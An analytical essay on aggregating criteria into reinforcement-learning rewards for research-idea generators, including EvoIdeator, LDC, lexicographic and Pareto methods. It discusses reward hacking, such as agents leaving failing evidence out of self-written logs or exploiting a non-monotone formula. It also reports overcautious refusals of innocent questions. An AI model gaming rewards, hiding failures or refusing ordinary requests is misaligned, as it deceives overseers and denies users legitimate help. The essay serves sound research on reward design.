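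Showing the judge the logs and code helps more with hidden flaws. With them, the auditor would have passed 17% of papers with leaked data and 78% of clean ones. It would still have missed a third of cases where a system chose its results by test score. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not catch misconduct that never appears in the logs. The software that runs the experiments should therefore write the logs, because an agent that writes its own could learn to leave out anything that would make it fail the gate.

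## EvoIdeator: putting scientific rigour before other criteria

Unlike a gate, which stops rewarding soundness once a paper reaches the minimum, a lexicographic rule always rewards greater soundness. This is because the other criteria only break ties, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share a first letter. With soundness first, contribution second and presentation third, the four invented papers rank in the order 3, 1, 4, 2.

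Because the criterion scores are whole numbers from 1 to 4, a weighted sum with very unequal weights reproduces this order:

$$r = 16S + 4C + P$$

| | Soundness | Contribution | Presentation | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 63 | +0.45 |
| Paper 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 36 | −1.43 |
| Paper 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 75 | +1.29 |
| Paper 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 52 | −0.31 |

Raising both contribution and presentation from 1 to 4 adds 15 points, while one more point of soundness adds 16. A paper with a soundness of 4 and the lowest marks on everything else gets 69, and one with a soundness of 3 and top marks elsewhere gets 68. Higher scores elsewhere can't make up for a lost point of soundness, but an agent can keep any other weakness. If an agent can always make a trivial result slightly more rigorous by adding another replication, training will favour the replication over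 a better question.

### Ties, caps and tolerances

The four papers all have different soundness scores, so contribution and presentation don't affect their ranking. Those criteria matter only when papers tie on soundness. If a judge uses the scores 1 to 4 equally often, two unrelated papers tie a quarter of the time. On a scale from 1 to 100 used the same way, they tie 1% of the time, and averaging the judge's scores over several readings removes almost all remaining ties.

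A finer scale also lets noise in the judge's scores decide more comparisons. Suppose two papers are equally sound, but their average soundness scores are 3.04 and 2.97. The first paper wins even if it scores 1 for contribution and the other scores 4. Fan and colleagues point out that turning each judgment into a yes or no and counting the yeses produces many ties. These ties lose information in a plain sum, but under a lexicographic rule the later criteria matter only when the earlier ones tie.

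Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) noticed this problem in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed algorithms for rewards with several ordered components. Their main example is a hungry ass standing between two plates of food. If it eats from one plate, a thief may empty the other. Its first criterion is to eat enough to survive, and its second is to lose as few plates as possible. Gábor and colleagues note that the second criterion is useful only if several policies are equally good on the first, so they cap the first, and the ass gets no credit for food beyond what it needs to survive.

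A cap also works on the invented papers. If a soundness of 4 counts as 3, Papers 1 and 3 tie, contribution breaks the tie, and the order becomes 1, 3, 4, 2. A cap has the same drawback as a gate.

Allowing a margin is another way to create ties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) keep every action whose value on the first criterion is within a small margin of the best, then choose among those on the second criterion, and so on. They show that the 1998 algorithm is a special case with a margin of zero. With a margin of 1 on soundness and zero on contribution, Papers 3 and 1 remain after the first step, and Paper 1 is then chosen on contribution.

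Measuring the margin from the best option matters because comparing papers in pairs can produce a cycle. If a developer compares pairs and treats any two soundness scores within one point as tied, Paper 1 beats Paper 3 on contribution, Paper 4 beats Paper 1 on contribution, and Paper 3 beats Paper 4 on soundness. No scalar reward can express that cycle. Measuring from the best option avoids it but makes the outcome depend on the rest of the group. Without Paper 3, the best soundness score is 3, so Paper 4 falls within the margin and wins on contribution. A tolerance would therefore protect soundness least early in training, when few papers are rigorous.

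### Priorities between outputs and priorities between policies

Ranking single papers lexicographically is easier than ranking policies that way. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, and averaging allows trade-offs between criteria that the ranking of single papers forbids. Suppose one agent always writes papers with a soundness of 3 and the lowest marks on the other criteria. Its average reward under the formula above is 53. A second agent writes papers with a soundness of 3 and top marks on the other criteria nine times in ten, and writes Paper 4 the rest of the time. Its average reward is 66.4, although its average soundness is only 2.9. A strict priority on average soundness would rank the first agent higher. Skalse and colleagues point out that, in general, there is no straightforward way to write one scalar reward that never gives an agent a reason to put a less important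 goal first.

Skalse and colleagues therefore define lexicographic optimality for policies. A policy is lexicographically optimal if it achieves the highest expected first reward and, among the policies that do so, the highest expected second reward. One of their algorithms seeks such a policy using multipliers, like the constrained training described earlier. It sets the floor on the first reward just below the level that the policy has reached, whereas in constrained training the developer chooses the floor. This suits a developer who doesn't know how much soundness is attainable.

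For the invented papers, the algorithm would produce a very cautious agent. Average soundness is highest, at 4, when the agent writes only Paper 3. If the algorithm then maximizes merit while letting average soundness fall by 0.1, the agent writes Paper 3 in 95% of cases and Paper 4 in the rest. Average merit rises only from 2.5 to 2.575. Most people would probably prefer the second agent in the previous example to the first, which is why a developer may not want a strict priority at all.

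A priority can also apply to the training update instead of the reward. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, start with several specialist models, each trained on one goal, such as correct answers, good reasoning or brevity. For each output from the model in training, their method finds the most important goal on which the output is deficient and has that goal's specialist correct it. It then removes any part of the correction that would work against a more important specialist. Choosing the specialist by priority worked better than choosing one at random, and removing the conflicting parts further strengthened the two most important abilities. The method does not depend on exchange rates between scores, although it needs a reliable test of whether an output is deficient.

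### EvoIdeator's nine yes-or-no items

EvoIdeator is a system for writing research ideas, described in a March 2026 preprint. Its developers call its reward lexicographic. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, receives a research question and a short literature review, both prepared by language models from published papers. It then writes one idea with a problem, an approach, an experimental plan, expected outcomes, limitations and related work.

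The judge in training, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, checks the idea against nine requirements, one at a time:

- The five primary items are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, problem, risk and method.
- The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length.

The judge scores each checklist item 1 if the idea fully meets the requirement and 0 otherwise, and is told to choose 0 when unsure. For every 0, it quotes a short passage from the idea, explains the problem and suggests a revision. The policy uses these comments to write an improved version. The main novelty of the system is that the score and the comments come from the same checklist.

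Yes-or-no items suit a lexicographic rule because they produce ties on the primary items, which the secondary items can then break. If ideas meet each primary item 60% of the time, independently, two ideas meet the same number in about a quarter of cases.

### A reward that falls when an idea improves

Let $N_1$ be the number of primary items that an idea meets, and $N_2$ the number of secondary items. The reward, as the preprint prints it, is

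$$r=\begin{cases}N_1 & \text{if } N_1\ge 4\\ N_1+N_2 & \text{if } N_1<4\end{cases}$$

An idea that meets all nine requirements earns a reward of 5, but one that meets only three of the five primary requirements and all four secondary ones earns 7. If the second idea lacks only a convincing method and a discussion of risks, adding the discussion brings it to four primary requirements and cuts its reward from 7 to 4. The formula is therefore neither lexicographic nor monotone, because meeting one more primary requirement can lower the reward.

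*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists monotonicity among four properties that a checklist reward for GRPO should have. Every rule discussed so far that treats the criteria as scores to maximize is monotonic, at least for single outputs.

The table compares the printed formula with two alternatives. The first swaps the formula's two cases, so that secondary items count only if an idea meets four primary items. The second is $5N_1+N_2$.

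| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Printed formula | Cases swapped | $5N_1+N_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Under the printed formula, a tidy, innovative idea that meets none of the primary requirements gets the same reward as one that meets four of them. If GRPO compared the ideas in the first, third, fourth and fifth rows, the idea that meets three primary and four secondary requirements would get an advantage of +1.61. The idea that meets every requirement would get −0.23, so training would make the model less likely to generate it.

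Whether an agent would end up there depends on where it starts. When an agent meets fewer than four primary items, the formula is a plain sum, so secondary items can make up for missing primary ones. An agent that meets three primary items and two or more secondary ones loses reward by meeting a fourth primary item, so it has a reason to stay at three. An agent that already meets all five primary items loses a point if it drops one, and gains only if it drops two at once and meets at least three secondary items. The formula therefore has two peaks with a dip between them, and an agent that is already rigorous may never cross the dip.

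The formula may be a misprint. The developers write that the reward puts the primary items first, and the formula would fit that description much better if its two cases were swapped. The training code may well have used a different rule. But the preprint's appendix, which contains the prompts and the score curves for each item, doesn't correct the formula, and Gu and colleagues still cite the preprint rather than a later version.

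### Why a weight of five works

The swapped version would fix the worst fault, but it isn't lexicographic either. Four primary and four secondary items would earn 8, while five primary items alone would earn 5. Once past the threshold, an agent could permanently leave out the hardest primary item and make up for it with better writing and layout.

The formula $5N_1+N_2$ ranks ideas in the order the developers describe, because an idea can meet at most four secondary items and one more primary item, worth 5, always outweighs them. All 30 combinations of counts get different rewards, from 0 to 29. Any weight above 4 would give the same order, although GRPO's advantages would depend on the weight. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so when all the ideas in a group meet the same number of primary items, their advantages are the same as if only the secondary items were rewarded.

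This formula treats the five primary items as interchangeable, so an infeasible idea can tie with one that merely fails to discuss its risks. A developer who wants a strict order among all nine items could give them weights of 256, 128, 64 and so on down to 1, so that each weight is larger than all the later ones together. The first item would then dominate training, which is a poor choice unless the judge assesses it very well. With either set of weights, an agent could still raise its average reward by doing worse on important items in a few ideas and better on less important items in many. Under $5N_1+N_2$, for example, the average rises if the agent misses one more primary item in every tenth idea but gains more than half a secondary item per idea.

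*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Additional criteria refine the score only if the response passes this test, which is the reverse of EvoIdeator's printed formula. Such a strict rule would have left EvoIdeator with too little signal to train on. Even after training and revision, only 35% of its ideas met the risk requirement, so at least 65% would have received zero reward.

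### What training and feedback changed

The developers tested each model twice, first on its initial idea and then on a revision. Another DeepSeek model, V3.2, graded the results. The table shows the average number of the nine items that EvoIdeator's ideas met, with 95% confidence intervals, for each model that supplied comments.

| Source of the comments | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
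| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B | 4.07 ± 0.19 | 5.64 ± 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (the training judge) | 4.09 ± 0.17 | 5.81 ± 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.05 ± 0.18 | 6.02 ± 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.97 ± 0.19 | 5.13 ± 0.25 |

Comments from any of the four models helped a great deal. The developers conclude that stronger DeepSeek models give better feedback, but the intervals of neighbouring DeepSeek models overlap widely. They also conclude that the policy has trouble with the style of Gemini's comments because it never saw that style in training. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the revisions, so ideas revised on its advice may have scored higher because they fit how it interprets the checklist. This could also explain part of Gemini's disadvantage.

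The scores for individual items are more relevant to the reward. After revision, EvoIdeator scored 0.99 on grounding. It led by 0.94 to 0.91 on the problem item and by 0.35 to 0.19 on the risk item. It beat Gemini 3 Flash on every primary item except feasibility, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on three of the five. The developers caution that DeepSeek-V3.2 may have favoured its own ideas when grading them. These are strong results for a model with 4 billion parameters, but language models did all the grading and no human experts checked it.

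EvoIdeator did worse on innovation and length. The developers take this as confirmation that the policy was "behaving exactly as optimized", giving up strict formatting for sound, falsifiable ideas. They acknowledge that the reward scheme sometimes led the policy to neglect these secondary items, and they suggest adaptive weights or Pareto methods. The policy was prompted to make its ideas as novel as possible while keeping them feasible, so the weak innovation score suggests that the reward influenced it more than the instruction did.

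To separate the effects of training and comments, the developers also tested the untrained model with and without comments, and a version trained without comments that had to correct itself. Both trained versions scored well above the untrained model on their first ideas, but only the models that received comments improved on revision. The gap between EvoIdeator and the untrained model with comments stayed about the same after revision, so training improved the first idea but did not make the model noticeably better at using comments. The version trained without comments was also tested without them. It might have improved as much as EvoIdeator if it had received them, in which case the reward alone would explain the gains from training.

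None of these comparisons changes the aggregation rule, so we can't tell whether a plain sum of the nine items, or $5N_1+N_2$, would have produced better or worse ideas with the same judge and comments.

### Counts that would reveal exploitation

Average item scores can't show whether the policy exploited the printed formula, because the reward depends on which items an idea meets together. Consider two agents that each write two kinds of idea equally often:

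| | First kind of idea | Second kind of idea | Average items met | Average printed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 5 primary, 0 secondary | 3 primary, 4 secondary | 6 | 6 |
| Agent Y | 5 primary, 4 secondary | 3 primary, 0 secondary | 6 | 4 |

If both agents miss the same two primary items in their weaker ideas, they have the same average score on each of the nine items. Agent X's reward is still 50% higher than Agent Y's, because Agent X's less rigorous ideas get the full secondary bonus. Agent Y's best ideas meet every requirement but get no credit for the secondary ones.

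EvoIdeator scores low on innovation and length, which is some evidence against wholesale exploitation, since a policy that had settled at three primary and four secondary items would score well on both. But the low scores would be equally unsurprising under a true lexicographic rule, or under the printed formula if most ideas met at least four primary items. The risk score doesn't settle whether most ideas did. An idea that fails on risk meets four primary items only if it meets all the others, so the answer depends largely on whether the ideas that fail on risk are also the ones that fail on feasibility and method.

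A table with the number of ideas at each combination of primary and secondary counts, before and after training, would show whether exploitation occurred. A growing share of ideas with exactly three primary items and three or four secondary ones would indicate exploitation, particularly if the share with four or five primary items shrank. The counts should come from the judge used in training, since its verdicts determined the reward.

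The training logs would help even without such a table. Under the printed formula, an idea with four or more primary items earns at most 5, so an average reward above 5 would prove that the policy was collecting secondary points on less rigorous ideas. The formula's maximum is 7, so a single reward of 8 or 9 would show that the code used a different rule.

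## LDC: separate rewards for each criterion and Pareto methods

Lexicographic rules, like all the rules discussed so far, fix the trade-off between criteria before training begins. A developer can also train for each criterion separately and choose the balance later, when the model writes. *LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, first released in December 2024 and since revised) uses this approach to build a generator of machine-learning research ideas.

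### Three reward models and three controllers

The policy reads a research paper and proposes a follow-up idea with a method and an experiment plan. It first learned the format from 1,000 examples. Three reward models then scored its ideas for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Feasibility here means that someone with limited computing power could carry out the idea in one or two months, and effectiveness means it would probably improve experimental results. Soundness has no separate reward, although the lowest feasibility grade covers fundamentally flawed ideas and experiments.

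The training labels came from 3,271 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024. Reviewers supplied only the 2023 novelty scores. The team prompted Llama 3 to infer the 2024 novelty scores, and all the feasibility and effectiveness scores, from each paper and its reviewers' comments. The three reward models are therefore less independent than they look, because any bias in Llama 3's labels could affect all of them.

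On 90 new ideas, the rank correlations between the reward models' scores and expert scores were 0.71 for novelty, 0.80 for feasibility and 0.74 for effectiveness. The ideas came from three versions of the system that differed in quality, which makes high correlations easier to reach. In reinforcement learning, the reward models have to compare ideas from a single policy, which are harder to tell apart.

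For each criterion, the team used reinforcement learning to train a controller, a matrix that shifts the model's internal activations $h$ toward higher scores on that criterion. When the model writes, the shifts are added together:

$$h' = h + \epsilon_n W_n h + \epsilon_f W_f h + \epsilon_e W_e h$$

$W_n$, $W_f$ and $W_e$ are the controllers for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, and each $\epsilon$ sets a controller's strength. Each strength was 1 during training, but a user can change it without retraining.

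A small recurrent network, called a decoder, can also set new strengths, from 0 to 5, for each sentence. To train it, the team collected 1,000 of the model's ideas with overall scores above 8, scored every sentence with the three reward models, and converted the scores into strengths. The decoder learned to predict each sentence's strengths from the preceding sentences. It tends to emphasize novelty in the method and feasibility in the experiment plan.

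### What each controller gained and lost

GPT-4, with access to related papers, scored the ideas from 1 to 10. These are the results for the version built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, along with ResearchAgent, an earlier system that prompts a model without training it:

| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
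| Reinforcement learning, no controllers | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Novelty controller only | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility controller only | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Effectiveness controller only | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| All three, fixed strengths | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| All three, strengths set by the decoder | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Each controller raised the score for its own criterion by 0.7 to 1.1 points, but the novelty and feasibility controllers each lowered the other's score. With all three controllers on, every score was higher than with none, so some of the improvement did not require lowering another score. Adjusting the controllers' strengths sentence by sentence added another 0.1 to 0.3 points.

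Fifteen researchers also graded ideas for 30 papers, with three graders per idea. The full system scored higher than the version without controllers on novelty (5.7 against 5.2) and feasibility (6.4 against 5.7), but slightly lower on effectiveness (5.4 against 5.5).

The overall scores show that GPT-4 gives more weight to novelty than to feasibility. The novelty controller raised the overall score by 0.1, while the feasibility controller lowered it by 0.4, even though the feasibility controller had the higher plain average of the three criteria (5.73 versus 5.67). An agent trained on this overall score would have an incentive to sacrifice feasibility for novelty.

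Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, use LDC as a case study in how research ideas develop. Li is also LDC's first author. They point out that reinforcement learning without controllers already beat ResearchAgent on the overall score, 5.7 to 5.3, so a developer who saw only that number might have stopped there. But its feasibility score was 0.3 points lower than ResearchAgent's. They say the idea for the controllers came from earlier papers describing a trade-off between novelty and feasibility.

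### The price of novelty

The team measured that trade-off by increasing the strength of the novelty controller:

| Strength of the novelty controller | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Novelty | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

Increasing the strength from 1.0 to 4.0 raised novelty by 0.9 points and lowered feasibility by 1.2. Increasing it from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered feasibility by 0.3 points without raising novelty, so 2.0 is a worse setting than 1.0 on these two criteria. The scores at a strength of 1.0 don't match the earlier result for the novelty controller alone (6.3 for novelty and 5.3 for feasibility). Li and Chen describe the sweep as an analysis of the finished system, which may explain the difference.

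The other three settings lie on a straight line, at least after rounding, with feasibility falling 1.33 points for each point of novelty gained. A weighted sum is therefore highest at a strength of 1.0 if novelty has less than 1.33 times the weight of feasibility, and at 4.0 if it has more. A strength of 3.0 never scores higher than both of the others. A developer who wanted a moderate compromise and raised the ratio of novelty's weight to feasibility's from 1.3 to 1.4 would move from the most feasible setting to the least feasible one.

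### Two arguments against a summed reward

In an appendix, Li and colleagues give two reasons for training the controllers separately. The first is that the gradients for different criteria can conflict. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a reward fastest. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for feasibility, (0, 1) for effectiveness and (−1, 0) for novelty. With equal weights, the combined gradient is (0, 1/3). The feasibility and novelty gradients cancel out, so the update improves only effectiveness.

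The conflict in this example is real, and training the controllers separately only postpones it. When the model writes, the formula adds the three shifts together, so if the novelty and feasibility controllers push the activations in opposite directions, they still cancel. The results are consistent with some interference, since with all three controllers at fixed strengths, each criterion scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than with its own controller alone.

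Their other reason is that a weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises between criteria, while the decoder may reach them. Nothing guarantees that it will, because no controller learned to work with the others. None of the ablations trains a controller on a summed reward, so both arguments remain untested for research ideas. But the claim about missed compromises is mathematical, and the four invented papers are enough to show when it holds.

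### Why no weighted sum singles out Paper 1

One paper Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one.

| | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Paper 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Paper 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Paper 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Paper 4 dominates Paper 2 because it is sounder and equal on every other criterion. In every other pair, neither paper dominates, so Papers 1, 3 and 4 form the Pareto front.

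Dominance needs no weights, but it leaves three papers unranked. A weighted sum can put Paper 3 or Paper 4 first. It can never make Paper 1 the sole winner, whatever non-negative weights $w_S$, $w_P$ and $w_C$ the developer picks. To beat Paper 3, Paper 1 needs

$$3w_S+3w_P+3w_C > 4w_S+3w_P+2w_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_C > w_S$$

and to beat Paper 4, it needs

$$3w_S+3w_P+3w_C > 2w_S+4w_P+4w_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_S > w_P+w_C$$

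Since $w_P$ can't be negative, the second condition implies $w_S > w_C$, which contradicts the first. At best, Paper 1 is in a three-way tie, when presentation has no weight and the other two weights are equal.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the limit geometrically. Maximizing a weighted sum is like moving a flat sheet toward the front until it touches a point, with the weights setting the sheet's angle. The sheet can touch the parts of the front that bulge outward but not the dents (the non-convex parts). Paper 1 lies in a dent between Papers 3 and 4.

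This matters more or less depending on whether the developer cares about single papers or averages. In the constrained-training example, an even mixture of Papers 3 and 4 dominates Paper 1 on average, because the mixture matches Paper 1 on soundness and contribution and scores half a point higher on presentation. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that if policies can be mixed freely, the attainable averages form a convex set, which has no dents. A developer can mix two trained models by choosing one at random for each prompt. The usual objection to weighted sums is therefore much weaker for averages, although each reader still gets a single paper.

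### Rules that can select Paper 1

A gate or a shortfall penalty on soundness can put Paper 1 first, as earlier examples showed. So can several rules that treat the criteria symmetrically or nearly so:

| | Lowest score | Soundness × contribution | Product of all three | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3.00 |
| Paper 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Paper 3 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 2.69 |
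| Paper 4 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 2.86 |

Multiplying soundness by contribution favours Paper 1 because a product rewards balance, but including presentation is enough to put Paper 4 first.

The soft minimum comes from the way Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, adjust weights. Their system steers a chatbot toward several preferences without training it. As the model writes, it moves weight toward whichever preference the response has served worst so far:

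$$w_k \propto w_k^{\text{init}}\, e^{-s_k/\tau}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on preference $k$, $w_k^{\text{init}}$ is the user's initial weight, and $\tau$ controls how close the weights stay to the user's. The formula gives the weights that minimize the weighted score plus a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. The last column above shows the minimum of that sum for equal initial weights and $\tau=1$. For Paper 4, soundness would receive 79% of the weight. Using this minimum as a training reward would rank the papers 1, 4, 3, 2 and avoid the tie between Papers 3 and 4 under the plain minimum. A larger $\tau$ would bring the reward closer to an ordinary average.

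Luo and colleagues tested the adjustment on chatbot preferences, not on research. In an ablation with a small model, it slightly raised the average of each response's lowest preference score, from 1.80 to 1.87 out of 5.

### Training a set of policies

A developer can train policies for many compromises between the criteria, rather than choosing one, and let the user pick. The most direct way is to train a separate policy for each set of weights, but this takes a lot of compute. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small portfolio of policies that serves many weightings reasonably well. It still defines a policy's value to a given user as a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

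*Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a cheaper method. The developer trains one copy of a model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(w)=w_1\theta_1+w_2\theta_2+\dots$$

A user who wants 70% novelty and 30% feasibility would get a model in which each parameter is 0.7 times its value in the novelty model plus 0.3 times its value in the feasibility model. This requires no further training, but both models must have been trained from the same starting model. Bone Soups, a later variant, trains each model on a mixture of the rewards before averaging.

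Another option is to train a single policy that takes the weights as part of its input. In MAESTRO, a system by Lee and colleagues, prompts begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," and the reward uses the same weights. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the mix of weights toward those on which the policy currently performs worst, so that the policy also trains on difficult compromises.

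To compare such methods, researchers often use hypervolume. Each policy's scores mark the corner of a box that extends down to a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume is the total volume that the boxes cover. It grows when a policy improves on the current front or fills a gap in it. Lee and colleagues compared five methods using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the two criteria:

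| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Reward at the worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Panacea (weights built into the network) | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context (target scores in the prompt) | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded eleven separate policies that took 102 GPU hours to train. Its lead disappeared on a summarization task, where its hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47. The two rewards in that task hardly conflicted, so there was little trade-off to learn.

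A developer could first measure how much the rewards conflict, and skip the Pareto method if they conflict little. In the harmlessness and helpfulness data, the two rewards had a rank correlation of −0.66 on outputs from the model before reinforcement learning, compared with −0.19 for summarization. Average ICLR scores for soundness, presentation and contribution rise together, so there may be little trade-off between them for ordinary papers. Novelty and feasibility seem more likely to conflict, so a Pareto method may be more useful for them.

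Separate training and weight-conditioned training both maximize a weighted sum, so for a single prompt neither gives Paper 1 a higher reward than both Paper 3 and Paper 4. Parameter averaging is less predictable. A model halfway between one that writes Paper 3 and one that writes Paper 4 might write something balanced or something worse than either, because no reward was applied to the averaged model itself. LDC's combined controllers are similarly hard to predict.

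### Hypervolume as a reward

Hypervolume can also serve as the reward. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) uses it to replace the weighted sum of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance scores in GRPO. If each output's reward is the volume of its own box, that reward is the product of the distances between its scores and the reference point. With the reference point at zero, the reward for each paper in the earlier table is the product of its three scores, which ranks Paper 4 first.

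The volumes depend heavily on the reference point. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* follows the common practice of placing it slightly below the worst scores. If it is 0.1 below the lowest score on each criterion among the four papers, the volumes are 0.23 for Paper 1, 0.23 for Paper 2, 0.03 for Paper 3 and 2.54 for Paper 4. Paper 1, which is solid, now ties with Paper 2, which is unsound. Papers 1 and 3 have the lowest presentation score in the group, so their boxes are only 0.1 thick in that dimension, and a one-point difference in presentation outweighs two or three points of soundness.

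Another method rewards an output for the hypervolume it adds to an existing collection. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to train a model that designs digital circuits. The model is given earlier circuits and their measured properties and proposes a new one. New circuits are then added to the collection for the next round of training.

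Suppose a research agent's collection already contains Papers 3 and 4. Measured from zero, their boxes cover a volume of 44. Adding Paper 1 raises it to 47, for a reward of 3, while adding Paper 2 or another copy of Paper 3 or 4 earns nothing. This rule can therefore reward papers in the concave part of the Pareto front, which weighted sums miss, and discourage the agent from writing the same kind of paper repeatedly. But the reward depends on what the collection lacks, so the unsound Paper 2 would earn 7 if the collection contained only Papers 1 and 3.

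Lu and colleagues use added hypervolume more indirectly. After each training step, they test the policy on held-out problems, measure how much hypervolume the result adds to the best results so far, and multiply all the rewards in the next step by a factor that grows with this gain. The rewards are still a fixed weighted sum. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, the method raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens. With weights that favoured brevity and clarity, accuracy rose only from 83.7% to 84.0% and answers grew from 650 to 731 tokens.

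The GRPO results are hard to attribute to the method. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Unless Lu and colleagues left out the division, these differences are probably variation between runs. The multiplier does change the size of the update in REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm they also tested. There, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5% under the accuracy-focused weights. Under either algorithm, the multiplier leaves the ranking of outputs within a group unchanged, so it could not favour Paper 1.

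As of October 2026, no published research agent seems to have been trained with a hypervolume reward or conditioned on weights for its review criteria. LDC comes closest, since a user can adjust its balance between criteria after training. Circuit design is an easier setting because software can measure a circuit's properties, while a research agent's scores would come from judges.

### Choosing a point on the front

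Pareto methods postpone aggregation but don't remove it. Postponing it helps because a developer can look at LDC's sweep and see how much each gain in novelty lowers the other scores before choosing a trade-off. But someone still has to choose the controller strengths, the weights in the prompt or the paper to submit. LDC's decoder sets the strengths automatically, but it learned them from ideas with an overall score above 8, so its training examples depended partly on the trade-offs between criteria implicit in that score.

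Without that choice, a Pareto rule is very permissive. A paper with the highest presentation score in its group can't be dominated by papers with lower presentation scores, however unsound it is. The unsound Paper 2 is off the front only because Paper 4 dominates it, and it would join the front if the agent stopped writing papers like Paper 4. Adding criteria makes the rule more permissive. If eight papers had independent random scores without ties, an average of 2.7 would be on the front with two criteria, 4.5 with three and 6.7 with five. A reward for being on the front would then be the same for most of the group.

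Errors in a single judge can also change the front. If confident wording raised Paper 2's judged soundness from 1 to 3, Paper 2 would dominate both Paper 4 and the solid Paper 1. The policies at the ends of a front are especially vulnerable to such errors, because each was trained against one judge with little or no weight on the others. A research agent trained only for novelty could propose invented genes without penalty, as Owkin's agent did before the company added a database check.

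Lee and colleagues found a case of this in chatbots. On one dataset, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a different harmlessness model penalized them. All the methods they compared had this problem. Under the new reward models, MAESTRO kept its lead, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse than the methods trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that it had overfit to its original reward models.

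Luo and colleagues report that trained methods, including separate policies for each weighting, produced smooth fronts but were more likely than prompting to exploit the reward models with nearly meaningless responses. Their own method needs no training, so they have an interest in this finding, but it is consistent with the yogurt example. A smooth front shows that the policy responds to the weights, but the judges' scores alone cannot show whether the outputs are good. Developers should therefore have other judges, preferably people, grade outputs from several points along the front, including the ends.
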